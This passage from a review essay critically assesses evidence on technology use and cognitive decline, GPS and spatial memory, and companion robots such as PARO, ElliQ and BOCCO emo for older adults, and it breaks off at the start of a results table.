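Researchers could easily add a direct test of the claim to any of these studies. After some months, they would switch off the reminders in one group for a week, and ask both that group and people who had never had reminders to make a few phone calls at set times. To test whether people remember to take medicines, they would need to use a safer substitute, such as vitamin pills.

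### Technology use and cognitive impairment

The trials lasted 18 months at most, but digital dementia is a claim about decades. For a longer view, researchers have compared older people who use technology with those who don't. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 such studies of computers, smartphones and the internet, with 411,430 people whose average age was 69 at the start. Technology users had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that followed people over time, they also declined at a lower rate (hazard ratio 0.74).

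The odds of impairment are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio of 0.42 means that technology users' odds were 42 per cent of other people's. The digital dementia hypothesis predicts the opposite. Benge and Scullin instead propose "technological reserve", the idea that devices encourage behaviour that protects thinking. People may use them to solve puzzles, stay in touch with friends, or keep appointments they would otherwise miss.

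The trouble is that cognitive decline can also stop people using technology. A man in the early stages of dementia may give up online banking because he gets lost in the menus, and a survey will then count him as an impaired person who doesn't use technology. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that devices do nothing for memory, good or bad, and that 700 out of 1,000 older people use them. Two hundred of the 1,000 become impaired, including 140 of the users, and 40 of those 140 give up their devices. A survey would then find:

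| | Impaired | Not impaired | Odds of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use devices | 100 | 560 | 0.179 |
| Don't use devices | 100 | 240 | 0.417 |

The odds ratio is 0.179 / 0.417, or 0.43, almost the same as in the meta-analysis, even though the devices in the example have no effect.

Studies that follow people who are healthy at the start are less open to this problem, and Benge and Scullin included many, with an average follow-up of about six years. But dementia can take longer than that to develop, so some participants may already have been avoiding new devices when the studies began. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an analysis of an American cohort, found that memory for events declined faster in people who stopped shopping online, while orientation declined more slowly in those who took up online banking. The same pattern would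 appear whether using technology slowed the decline or the decline led people to use less technology.

Education and income could also create a link, because people with more schooling and money are more likely to own a computer, and they tend to have better health and do better on memory tests. Benge and Scullin reply that the link remained after adjustment for these factors and also appeared in the best-quality studies. This answers the simplest version of the objection, that technology users are just richer. However, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (Benge and Scullin, 2026), a brief for policymakers, counts only 15 studies that adjusted for socio-economic status and 22 that adjusted for health. Adjusting for income also does not account for people who give up their devices because they are declining.

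The size of the link is also a reason for caution. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, it was comparable to or larger than the links earlier research had found for physical activity and lower blood pressure. Using a phone would have to be remarkably good for the brain to produce a link that large by itself. Benge told Scientific American that "Correlation is not causation", and the meta-analysis calls for research into both how technology use affects cognition and how cognition affects technology use. The policy brief says less cautiously that technology use "likely supports cognitive health".

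A later meta-analysis, *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function*, pooled studies of people who did not use digital technology and found an odds ratio of 2.22 for reduced cognitive function, equivalent to 0.45 for users. This agrees with Benge and Scullin's figure, which is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the studies they picked, but the newer figure also comes from observation and has the same weakness. Still, the research shows that technology use in this generation has not gone together with worse thinking, contrary to the simple version of digital dementia. Those people first learned to use computers and phones as adults, and the studies Benge and Scullin reviewed appeared between 2011 and 2024, so few of the participants can have relied on an AI chatbot for years.

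### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Navigation is a more specific skill than memory in general, and a satellite navigation device (GPS) can do nearly all of it for the user. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal without navigation aids. The drivers were 19 to 35 years old, so the study is only indirect evidence about older people.

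Dahmani and Bohbot distinguish two ways of finding a route. One is to learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another, which relies on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The other, which relies on a different region, is to learn a series of responses, such as turning left at the church. Following GPS instructions resembles the second method, so heavy users might get less practice at the first.

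One of their tests uses a virtual maze with 12 paths leading out from the centre, surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids. The person sees two neighbouring paths at a time and has to learn which one contains an object. She can learn where that path lies relative to the landmarks, or learn to go left when she sees the pyramids. The researchers then show the paths in new pairs, leaving the objects where they were. Someone who learned where the paths lie still finds the objects, but someone who learned to go left may now choose an empty path.

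Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse in the first round with new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation, so GPS use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. In a second maze, heavier users noticed fewer landmarks and drew less accurate maps. Many other comparisons showed no clear link.

Three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first study had declined more in the second round of the maze test (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). These are large correlations, but with 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can produce or hide them. The results also don't match the first study very well. At the start, GPS use was associated with worse scores in the first round of the maze test but not the second, while at the follow-up it was associated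 with a decline in the second round but not the first.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, which they did not. This argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate, but in the same study, drivers who rated their sense of direction higher did somewhat worse in the second round of the maze test. Among the 13 drivers who returned for the follow-up, the confidence interval for the link between GPS use and changes in self-rated direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, a range that includes both strong negative and strong positive links. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up, though the title of their paper is more definite.

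Later research supports a link between GPS use and weaker spatial knowledge, but gives less support to the claim that GPS use is the cause. In 2024, Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability*. GPS use had a small negative correlation with knowledge of the environment (−0.18) and with self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). Its correlation with wayfinding (choosing and following a route) was 0.07 and not significant. The reviewers judged 69 per cent of the studies to have a moderate to high risk of bias.

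All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found worse environmental knowledge in heavier users. When researchers gave some people GPS and others a map or no GPS, two studies found worse knowledge with GPS, two found better and two found no difference. If GPS reliably stopped people learning their surroundings, the experimental results should have been more consistent. The questionnaire results could arise partly because people who find navigation hard choose to use GPS. *How is GPS used?* notes that people who depend more on it also report more anxiety about finding their way and a lower tendency to explore. The experiments mostly tested what people had learned on a particular route, which can't show whether years of use weaken navigation skills.

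The largest of these studies of older people also points towards compensation. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers with an average age of 71 and no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Those who used GPS more often rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory, which is almost the reverse of the Montreal result.

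GPS users also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among people who did poorly on the orientation test, those with GPS drove more than those without. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that GPS helps such people keep driving, although people who drive a lot also have more reason to buy a GPS. About 88 per cent of users turned it on rarely or only for some journeys, so they were still finding their own way much of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence about older people who follow instructions on every trip.

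### How both findings can be true

Technology use in general may be good for the mind even if GPS weakens one skill. Learning to use a smartphone at 70 takes effort, and messages from grandchildren give the owner something to think about and answer. But the phone's map may remove the need to notice landmarks, such as the bakery on the corner. A study of smartphone use could therefore find a benefit if it tested general thinking and a loss if it tested sense of place.

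The neuroscientist Chiara Scarampi says in Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults* that offloading tasks to reminders or GPS is not harmful in itself and can free mental capacity for more complex ones. That is plausible for a driver who uses the spare attention to watch the traffic. It is still unclear what happens to her ability to find her way without GPS once she stops practising, and this may or may not matter to her.

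Whether someone benefits from switching off a device depends largely on what they would do without it. A healthy 28-year-old driver who switches off GPS gets practice at finding the way, but a man with mild dementia who does without his pill reminder may just miss his pills, and there is little evidence that missing them would train his memory. The case for reminders is therefore strongest where prospective memory is already failing, even if the same reminders would deprive a healthy person of some practice. Navigation in early dementia is harder to judge, because walking a familiar route unaided may still be useful practice, but getting lost is dangerous.

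Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that GPS instructions could include landmarks, so that people pay attention to their surroundings again. An older woman who hears "turn left at the bakery" still gets to the clinic, and she may know where she is if the battery runs out on the way home. Researchers could test this by giving one group the usual instructions and another group instructions with landmarks. After a few months, they could ask both groups to find their way along a new route without the phone.

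## PARO, the robotic seal

PARO is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal. People with dementia hold it on their laps, stroke it and talk to it. AIST, a Japanese government institute, developed it as a form of animal therapy for places where a real animal would spread infections, trigger allergies or frighten residents. Researchers have studied it more than any other companion robot.

PARO doesn't do any task for its user, so residents are unlikely to lose skills through being helped, as Avorn and Langer found with jigsaw puzzles. Schulz's student visitors are a closer parallel, because a resident may come to count on the seal for comfort and feel worse when it is gone. Staff may spend less time with her if they think the seal is company enough. She may also mistake it for a live animal, which raises a separate objection about deception.

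### What PARO senses and does

PARO is 57 centimetres long and weighs about 2.5 kilograms. It has sensors for touch, light, sound and posture. It can move its neck, tail and flippers, open and close its eyes, and make the sounds of a young seal, but it can't crawl. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of similar devices, describes a basic model of emotions that lets PARO display states such as happiness, anger or sleepiness.

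PARO also adapts to its users. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software treats stroking as a positive signal and hitting as a negative one. If a resident strokes the robot whenever it lifts its head, it should lift its head more often. It can also learn to respond to a name. PARO learns from whether people stroke it, which is only a rough guide to whether they feel better.

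In the trials Lu and colleagues list, sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour, usually two or three times a week for five to twelve weeks. A nurse or therapist often led a group, passing the seal round and encouraging people to talk, so nobody can tell whether the seal or the person leading the group cheered people up.

### The same seal, switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of PARO, with 415 residents of 28 Australian nursing homes. All had a dementia diagnosis, and their average age was about 85. The researchers randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to the same seal with its robotics disabled, and nine to usual care.

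In the first two groups, a research assistant brought each resident the seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The assistant introduced it with the same short script each time, left the resident alone with it, and collected it 15 minutes later. On some days the assistants filmed the residents for 15 minutes before the session and 15 minutes during it. Other assistants then coded how long each resident looked at the seal or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. The score is the change from the first 15 minutes to the second. For residents in usual care, it is the change between the two halves of an ordinary afternoon half-hour.

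The table gives the differences between the groups in the main analysis, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure from the videos | PARO compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care | PARO compared with switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) |
| Neutral expression | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) |
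| Reduction in agitation | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) |
| Looking at the seal | (no seal) | (no seal) | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) |
| Talking to the seal | (no seal) | (no seal) | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) |

The robotics made the seal more interesting. Residents looked at the working seal much more than at the switched-off one (effect size 0.61) and talked to it a little more (0.29).

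Comparing PARO with a switched-off seal shows how much the robotics added to its effects on mood and agitation. PARO reduced agitation by 3.33 points more than usual care, and the switched-off seal accounts for 2.05 of those points. The robotics added the other 1.28, which chance could easily explain. For pleasure, the robotics added 0.79 of the 1.12 points, but chance could explain that too. The direct comparison of the two seals in the last column is the proper test of whether the robotics reduced agitation, and it showed no significant difference. PARO reduced agitation significantly more than usual care and the switched-off seal did not, but that is not enough to show that the robotics had an effect.

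Some of the switched-off seal's effect may come from the visits rather than the seal itself. Three times a week, someone walked up to the residents who received it, spoke to them and handed them something soft.

The benefits for mood and agitation were all small, with effect sizes of 0.20 or less. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks, and after ten weeks these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But many staff left the form blank or incomplete, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the videos.

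### Novelty, anger and the weeks afterwards

Moyle and colleagues also analysed each set of recordings separately. PARO increased pleasure by 6.6 points more than usual care in the first week, 4.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth. Its advantage over the switched-off seal shrank faster, from 5.5 points to 1.6 and then 1.2, and was no longer significant after the first week. Much of the pleasure added by the robotics therefore seems to have come from novelty.

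Five weeks after the sessions ended, the videos showed almost no differences between the groups, but they were a poor test of lasting effects. By then neither half of the recording included a seal, and a resident who had become happier all day would have looked equally happy in both halves. The staff ratings could have detected such a change. In those ratings, agitation fell by 3.95 points more in the PARO group than in usual care, with a confidence interval from 8.13 points more to 0.23 points less. That would be a useful lasting effect if it were real, but so many forms were missing that it needs another trial.

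The videos also showed more anger in the PARO group than in usual care during the first and fifth weeks. This came from only a few residents, who were angry because the session interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling the seal, or because the assistant took it away. They were not angry with the seal. Moyle and colleagues accept that this anger may be a harmful effect of PARO. Anger at losing the seal after 15 minutes suggests that some residents had become attached to it, but nobody measured what happened to them after the final visit.

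Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be adequate in place of PARO when money is short. They also advised care homes to use PARO when staff are busy elsewhere, but never as a replacement for staff time.

### PARO in hospital and robotic cats at home

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) describes an American hospital trial that compared PARO with human company. Forty-five patients with dementia or delirium had two one-hour sessions with PARO, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. Both groups started with average agitation scores of just over 9. After 20 minutes, the average was 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant, but the difference was not significant during the rest of the hour. Pain scores were also lower with PARO on the first day, but neither benefit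 lasted into the second day. Twenty calmer minutes may still help a frightened patient, for example while a nurse changes a dressing.

Cheaper robotic pets raise the same question as PARO about how much the robotics matter. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), Steven Albert and colleagues recruited 50 older people living at home, each with a carer, and gave half a robotic cat or dog of their choice. After four weeks, scores for positive emotions had risen from 40.7 to 45.9 in the group with pets and fallen from 43.7 to 41.6 in the group without. Negative emotions did not differ between the groups.

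The carers supplied all these ratings, and they knew who had a pet. Some owners showed the pet to visitors and talked about it even if they didn't play with it much, so part of the benefit may have come from the conversations. A stuffed cat might also start some of those conversations, and Albert and colleagues recommend it as the next comparison.

### Six group homes in Japan

Nursing homes are short of staff, so a robot that needs a therapist beside it will reach few residents. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested PARO with very little help from staff. In six Japanese group homes, a staff member put the seal on the table in the day room, announced "PARO is here", and invited people to play with it. Staff then stepped in only if somebody needed help to reach the seal or refused to share it, and took it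 away after an hour.

Some homes did this once a week and the others three times a week, for a month. Every home used PARO because Inoue and colleagues considered its benefits well enough established. The trial can therefore show whether more frequent sessions are better, but not whether PARO is better than an hour spent drinking tea or holding a stuffed seal.

The analysis included 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly homes and 32 in the others. The chief care worker rated each resident's symptoms, such as agitation, apathy and disturbed sleep, and how much those symptoms burdened staff.

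| Average score | Once a week: before → after | Three times a week: before → after | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | 8.5 → 8.8 | 5.4 → 3.7 | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) |
| Burden on carers | 9.5 → 10.0 | 5.8 → 3.0 | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) |

The burden on carers fell significantly more in the homes that used PARO more often, but the difference in symptoms was not significant. Inoue and colleagues call the change in symptoms clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the size of the trial. The pandemic left them well short of the 147 participants they wanted, so the trial may have missed a real benefit, but it is also possible that there was none.

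The evidence that burden fell also has weaknesses. Staff knew they were putting the seal out three times a week, and the head of the same team filled in the ratings. The homes that got more PARO also started with milder symptoms. With only six homes, one new colleague or one resident's better month could move the averages. One of the trial's authors works for the institute that developed PARO, which is another reason to repeat the trial independently.

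### Thirty-four trials together

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, June 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of social robots, with 2,476 participants in total. Eleven of the trials used PARO and 16 used humanoid robots. Fourteen enrolled older people with dementia or milder impairment, and 13 enrolled children, most of them autistic. Kim and Jeon were able to combine data from 20 trials. The results below are effect sizes (Hedges' *g*, corrected for small samples), and positive values favour the robots.

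| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 |
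| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 |

Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, anxiety and delusions, improved significantly. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the *average* effect is. The manager of a nursing home needs to know something else, namely what the effect might be in her home, which may differ from the average. A prediction interval estimates that range:

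*prediction interval* = *g* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

Here *SE* is the standard error of the average, *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies between settings, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. For neuropsychiatric symptoms this gives 0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.025), or 0.44 ± 0.86. More trials would shrink *SE*, but the homes would still differ. Even if researchers knew the average and *τ*² perfectly, the interval would run from about −0.14 to 1.02.

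Although the interval includes zero, the chance that a new home would get no benefit or do worse is only about one in eight on the figures above. This estimate is very rough because it relies on just six trials to show how much homes differ.

The result also depends heavily on which trials are included. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, it stayed significant in only one case out of six. One trial's table seems to show anxiety and depression scores rising with PARO, while its conclusion describes a decrease. Kim and Jeon counted it as a decrease, and without that trial the average is 0.40, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.91. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, and concluded that the evidence does not support routine use.

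Earlier reviews' conclusions about agitation were firmer, but their estimates were similar. Lu and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.37 in three trials of robotic pets, and *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents in care homes?* gives 0.32 for two trials of PARO. Kim and Jeon also found 0.32, but their interval is wider and includes zero, partly because they used a correction designed for small numbers of trials with inconsistent results.

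None of the seven outcomes measures whether residents became more or less independent, had more say over their day, or came to rely on the robot. This gap matters more than any of the averages for understanding when help weakens people. The tests of cognitive function come closest, since people take them without the robot, but they don't measure whether a resident still settles by herself after a bad dream, or seeks out other people when the seal is put away. The trials of social skills don't fill the gap either, because all five involved autistic children. A future trial could record how often residents approach one another on days without the robot, and how they react in the weeks after it is removed.

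### A more favourable review of loneliness

Kim and Jeon did not include loneliness as an outcome. *Wired for companionship* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,083 older people, reports that social robots reduced loneliness, with an effect size of 0.59 (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92). It calls robots an effective and scalable approach and urges care providers to consider them. Someone who read both reviews could easily think the evidence on robots had changed completely within a few months.

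The difference is partly due to the choice of studies. Kim and Jeon accepted only randomised trials, whereas just eight of the 19 loneliness studies had any control group. People who join a study when they are especially lonely may feel better a month later anyway, and visits from a friendly researcher with a questionnaire may help too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the studies with a control group found a larger average reduction, of 0.88, though their results varied widely. The review prints a confidence interval for them that includes zero next to a *p*-value of 0.042, which rules zero out, so a minus sign is probably missing.

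The reviews also differ in how they deal with disagreement between studies. Applying the prediction interval formula to all 19 loneliness studies gives a range from a reduction of about 1.7 to an increase of about 0.5. As in Kim and Jeon's results, the average effect is favourable, but another home might not see a benefit. *Wired for companionship* itself found larger effects in institutions than among people living independently, and larger effects in Japan and Turkey than in the United States.

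*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* reviews only randomised trials on loneliness. It includes three, with 190 participants in total. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.67, close to the figure from the larger review, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. Robots, particularly those that can talk, may well make some older people less lonely, but three trials are too few to show by how much.

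### Comfort for the resident or quiet for the staff

Agitation is a problem both for the person who feels it and for the people nearby. Staff may therefore use PARO because someone is distressed or because they are loud, and a lower agitation score does not distinguish between the two. If the person is shouting because they are in pain or need the toilet, using PARO to quieten them makes things worse. Moyle and colleagues suggest that unmet needs like these may be one reason PARO did not reduce staff ratings of agitation.

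Their videos give some evidence that PARO does more than quieten people. Residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less of the blank expression that was common in these homes. They also looked and talked more, whereas a sedated person would do less of both. However, Lu and colleagues list a later analysis of the same trial, which used armbands to count steps and found that they fell more in the PARO group, by day and by night. Less pacing at night is probably good for everybody. During the day, the drop could mean that a restless person has found something pleasant to do, but over months it could also weaken her legs.

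PARO may also be least useful for the people staff most want to calm. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes an analysis in which residents with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended the seal only for people with low to moderate agitation.

The best case that PARO benefits both residents and staff is its effect on medication. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* cites two studies in which PARO reduced the need for drugs to treat symptoms such as anxiety or agitation. Antipsychotic drugs can also calm a resident, but they increase the risk of death. If PARO lets a doctor prescribe less of them, the resident gains as much as the staff do. The group-home trial in Japan gives less reason to think residents benefit too, because its only significant result was about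 the carers and the researchers did not ask residents how they felt.

### When a resident refuses

Moyle's assistants asked for each resident's spoken agreement before every session, even if a relative had signed the consent form. The PARO group had an average of 26 of the 30 planned sessions, so residents may have declined some of them. In Japan, Inoue and colleagues excluded people who seemed to dislike the seal, and on the day, staff checked that the others were willing to take part. This was considerate, but it limits the results to people who don't mind PARO.

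The way staff offer PARO affects how easily a resident can refuse it. If it is on the day-room table, a resident who doesn't want it can ignore it. If someone puts it on her lap and leaves, she has to say no at once or wait for someone to remove it, because PARO can't move away on its own. Hitting it only registers as negative feedback on its latest behaviour.

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people at a nursing home about a different robot, which would find residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk there with them. Five of the 23 were residents, and the rest were carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. Every group agreed that the resident makes the final decision about refusing therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her before accepting a refusal.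 One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide".

The study involved five residents and a robot that was still being designed, so it can't show what residents in general think about persuasion. It does show that the pressure would come from carers and therapists, who saw getting people to therapy as part of looking after them. The therapists said they always try at least twice, and one doubted that a robot could tell whether another sentence might help. A robot that misjudges this could wear down somebody with dementia until she gives in, and the record would show that she attended. One resident also said she did not want to deal with the robot every day.

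There is less reason to persuade someone to use PARO than to attend physiotherapy, because someone who skips physiotherapy every week may lose the strength to walk, while someone who turns down the seal misses fifteen minutes of mild pleasure. If a person refuses the seal, staff should usually not offer it again that day. They can offer it later in the week, since a person with dementia may not remember that she enjoyed it last time, or may have been busy when she refused.

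## ElliQ and other talking companions in the home

ElliQ is a talking robot about the size of a small table lamp, which its makers designed mainly for people who live alone. Unlike PARO, which someone has to bring to a nursing home resident and later take away, ElliQ stays in its owner's kitchen or living room all day. It often speaks first. No nurse or therapist leads the conversation, and nobody may notice if the owner starts talking to the robot instead of her neighbours.

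The Israeli company Intuition Robotics put ElliQ on the market in 2022. That May, New York State's Office for the Aging announced it would give more than 800 of the robots to older residents. Other public bodies have followed, and Intuition Robotics (2026) now advertises "landmark statewide reimbursement" in Washington State.

### How ElliQ works

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes ElliQ as a proactive assistant that uses a camera and a microphone to sense what is happening in the room. Its upper part swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks, and a touch screen shows pictures and buttons. The software bases its suggestions on the user's habits and interests, her response to earlier suggestions, the time of day and an automatic estimate of her mood. It may suggest a quiz, a breathing exercise or a video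 call, or remind her to take her pills.

Before the launch, the company tested ElliQ with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 and used the results to adjust how often ElliQ speaks first. The company did not publish those results in a journal. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, outsiders can't tell how ElliQ learns from its users because the software is proprietary.

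*She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) describes a journalist's visit to Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow who had lived with ElliQ for four months. The robot greets her with "Good morning, peanut!" and asks how she slept. When she fell in her TV room, it heard her call and dialled her neighbour and then her daughter. She sometimes has to repeat herself, and it interrupts her conversations with other people whenever somebody says its name. She loves it, but she tells it nothing very personal because she doesn't quite trust a listening device.

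Local offices in New York decide who gets an ElliQ robot. They ask applicants how often they feel that nobody knows them well, and they exclude people with dementia, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). ElliQ's users there can therefore usually decide for themselves whether they want it, unlike many of the people who tried COACH or PARO. The state's average client is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with four to ten chronic conditions. The programme was to cost $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 for each of the 834 robots planned.

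### The claim of a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness

In August 2023, the state and the company announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent. Wessling (2023) repeated the claim in *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot*. A month later, Greg Olsen, who ran the state office, instead told Fry that 95 per cent of users had reported a reduction.

Most users of a companion robot can become less lonely even if their average loneliness falls only slightly. Suppose 100 people all score 50 on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. After a month with a robot, 95 of them score 48 and the other five still score 50. Loneliness has fallen for 95 per cent of them, but the average score has fallen by only 1.9 points, or about 4 per cent.

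The figure comes from 107 New Yorkers who had lived with ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler. The announcement described a pilot with more than 800 people, but Fry reports that New York had delivered just over 300 robots by late September 2023. The number was still below 800 in March 2026, at about 750, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

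More is known about a larger survey, which included some of the same New Yorkers. The company approached 278 users from 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and 173 answered. Eighty per cent agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 74 per cent said their quality of life was better or very much better. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reported that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9 per cent of the 173. Neither account explains the difference. The share with a better quality of life rises from 74 to 90 per cent if it includes people who answered "somewhat better", so the blog's loneliness figure may likewise include people who agreed only weakly.

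ElliQ asked its users the questions itself, and somebody who has grown fond of the robot may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped. The question was also about how people feel while the robot is with them, so the answers show at best an immediate benefit, judged from memory. A woman could truthfully report that benefit and still be as lonely overall as she was a year earlier. Nobody compared the users with similar people who had no robot, and some users would probably have become less lonely without it. Elicati's husband had died ten months before Fry's article appeared, and grief often eases with time.

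The survey left out anyone who had used ElliQ for less than 30 days, and the people who answered had used it on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely with the robot, the share of all 278 who did would be about 50 per cent; if all of them did, it would be 87 per cent. An earlier survey, Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, relied on 40 volunteers who had kept the robot for an average of 221 days. None of them denied that it made them feel less alone, but people who disliked ElliQ had probably already sent it back.

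In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), the health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent said that Intuition Robotics had mainly run the study itself and that the next step should be a randomised trial.

Some users may well have benefited a great deal. Marie Defrancesco, who is 82 and can't leave home because of leg problems, told Fry that she had been lonely and had "cried every night" since her sister's death six years before. Visits from a home health worker and a robotic dog helped, but she felt much better only after ElliQ arrived. Because she had been grieving for six years, it is less likely that she would have recovered at that moment without it. Her story can't show what percentage of users benefit, but it is a good reason to run the trial.

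### What thirty interactions a day can show

New York's figures also show heavy use. The state reported more than 30 interactions a day, six days a week, and 23 minutes of use per day, according to Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*. Fry and WAMC give averages of 33.6 and 37 interactions. The company and the state present this as a sign of success, while a critic might see it as a sign of dependence.

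Twenty-three minutes over 33.6 interactions averages about 41 seconds each. Many of them must be greetings, reminders or jokes, perhaps with a longer game or exercise once or twice a day. If users have other people to see, 23 minutes with ElliQ still leaves them most of the day to do so.

The count also depends partly on the robot. ElliQ invites its users to do something several times a day, and the averages don't separate the conversations it starts from those the user starts. The company could raise the averages by making ElliQ more talkative. According to Hoodline, the figure of 37 applies to active users, so it may leave out people who have stopped using ElliQ. There may be many of them. *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025) reports that only 40.8 per cent of the 191 older people in the study actively interacted with socially assistive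 robots.

Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of a user's interactions with ElliQ can indicate the user's "trust" in it. By that measure, a woman who panics whenever the robot is offline might appear to trust it deeply. Heavy use over many months does suggest that people still find ElliQ interesting or useful, whereas much of the pleasure that PARO's movements added had gone within five weeks. But heavy use can't show whether people are better off.

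Other measurements could. The table compares ElliQ's users with similar people who never had a robot.

| Measurement | If ElliQ only helps | If it causes harmful dependence | If it does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness while the robot is there | Lower | Often lower too | The same |
| Contact with other people | The same or more | Less | The same |
| Loneliness some weeks after the robot has gone | The same or lower | Higher | The same |

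The top row is closest to what the surveys asked about, but it is the least useful for detecting dependence. The same person may also get both the benefit and the harm. For example, a widow might sleep better with ElliQ in the flat but have stopped going to her card game.

The company could test whether the robot's prompts help without taking anybody's robot away, by setting half the robots, chosen at random, to speak first half as often for two months. If interactions fell but loneliness and contact with friends stayed the same, much of the activity would have been unnecessary. If loneliness rose, the prompts would have been helping.

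### A randomised trial in Tokyo

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial of another talking robot, BOCCO emo. The 73 participants were at least 65, lived alone in or near Tokyo, and were lonely according to a short questionnaire. None had a known physical or cognitive impairment. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of them to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to have no new service. The 68 who completed the study, 34 in each group, had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

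BOCCO emo delivered quizzes and reminders automatically, but people wrote its other replies. When a participant told the robot about her day, a trained operator received the message and wrote an answer for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also type messages on a phone for the robot to read out.

| Average score | With the robot: before → after | Without it: before → after | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
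|---|---|---|---|
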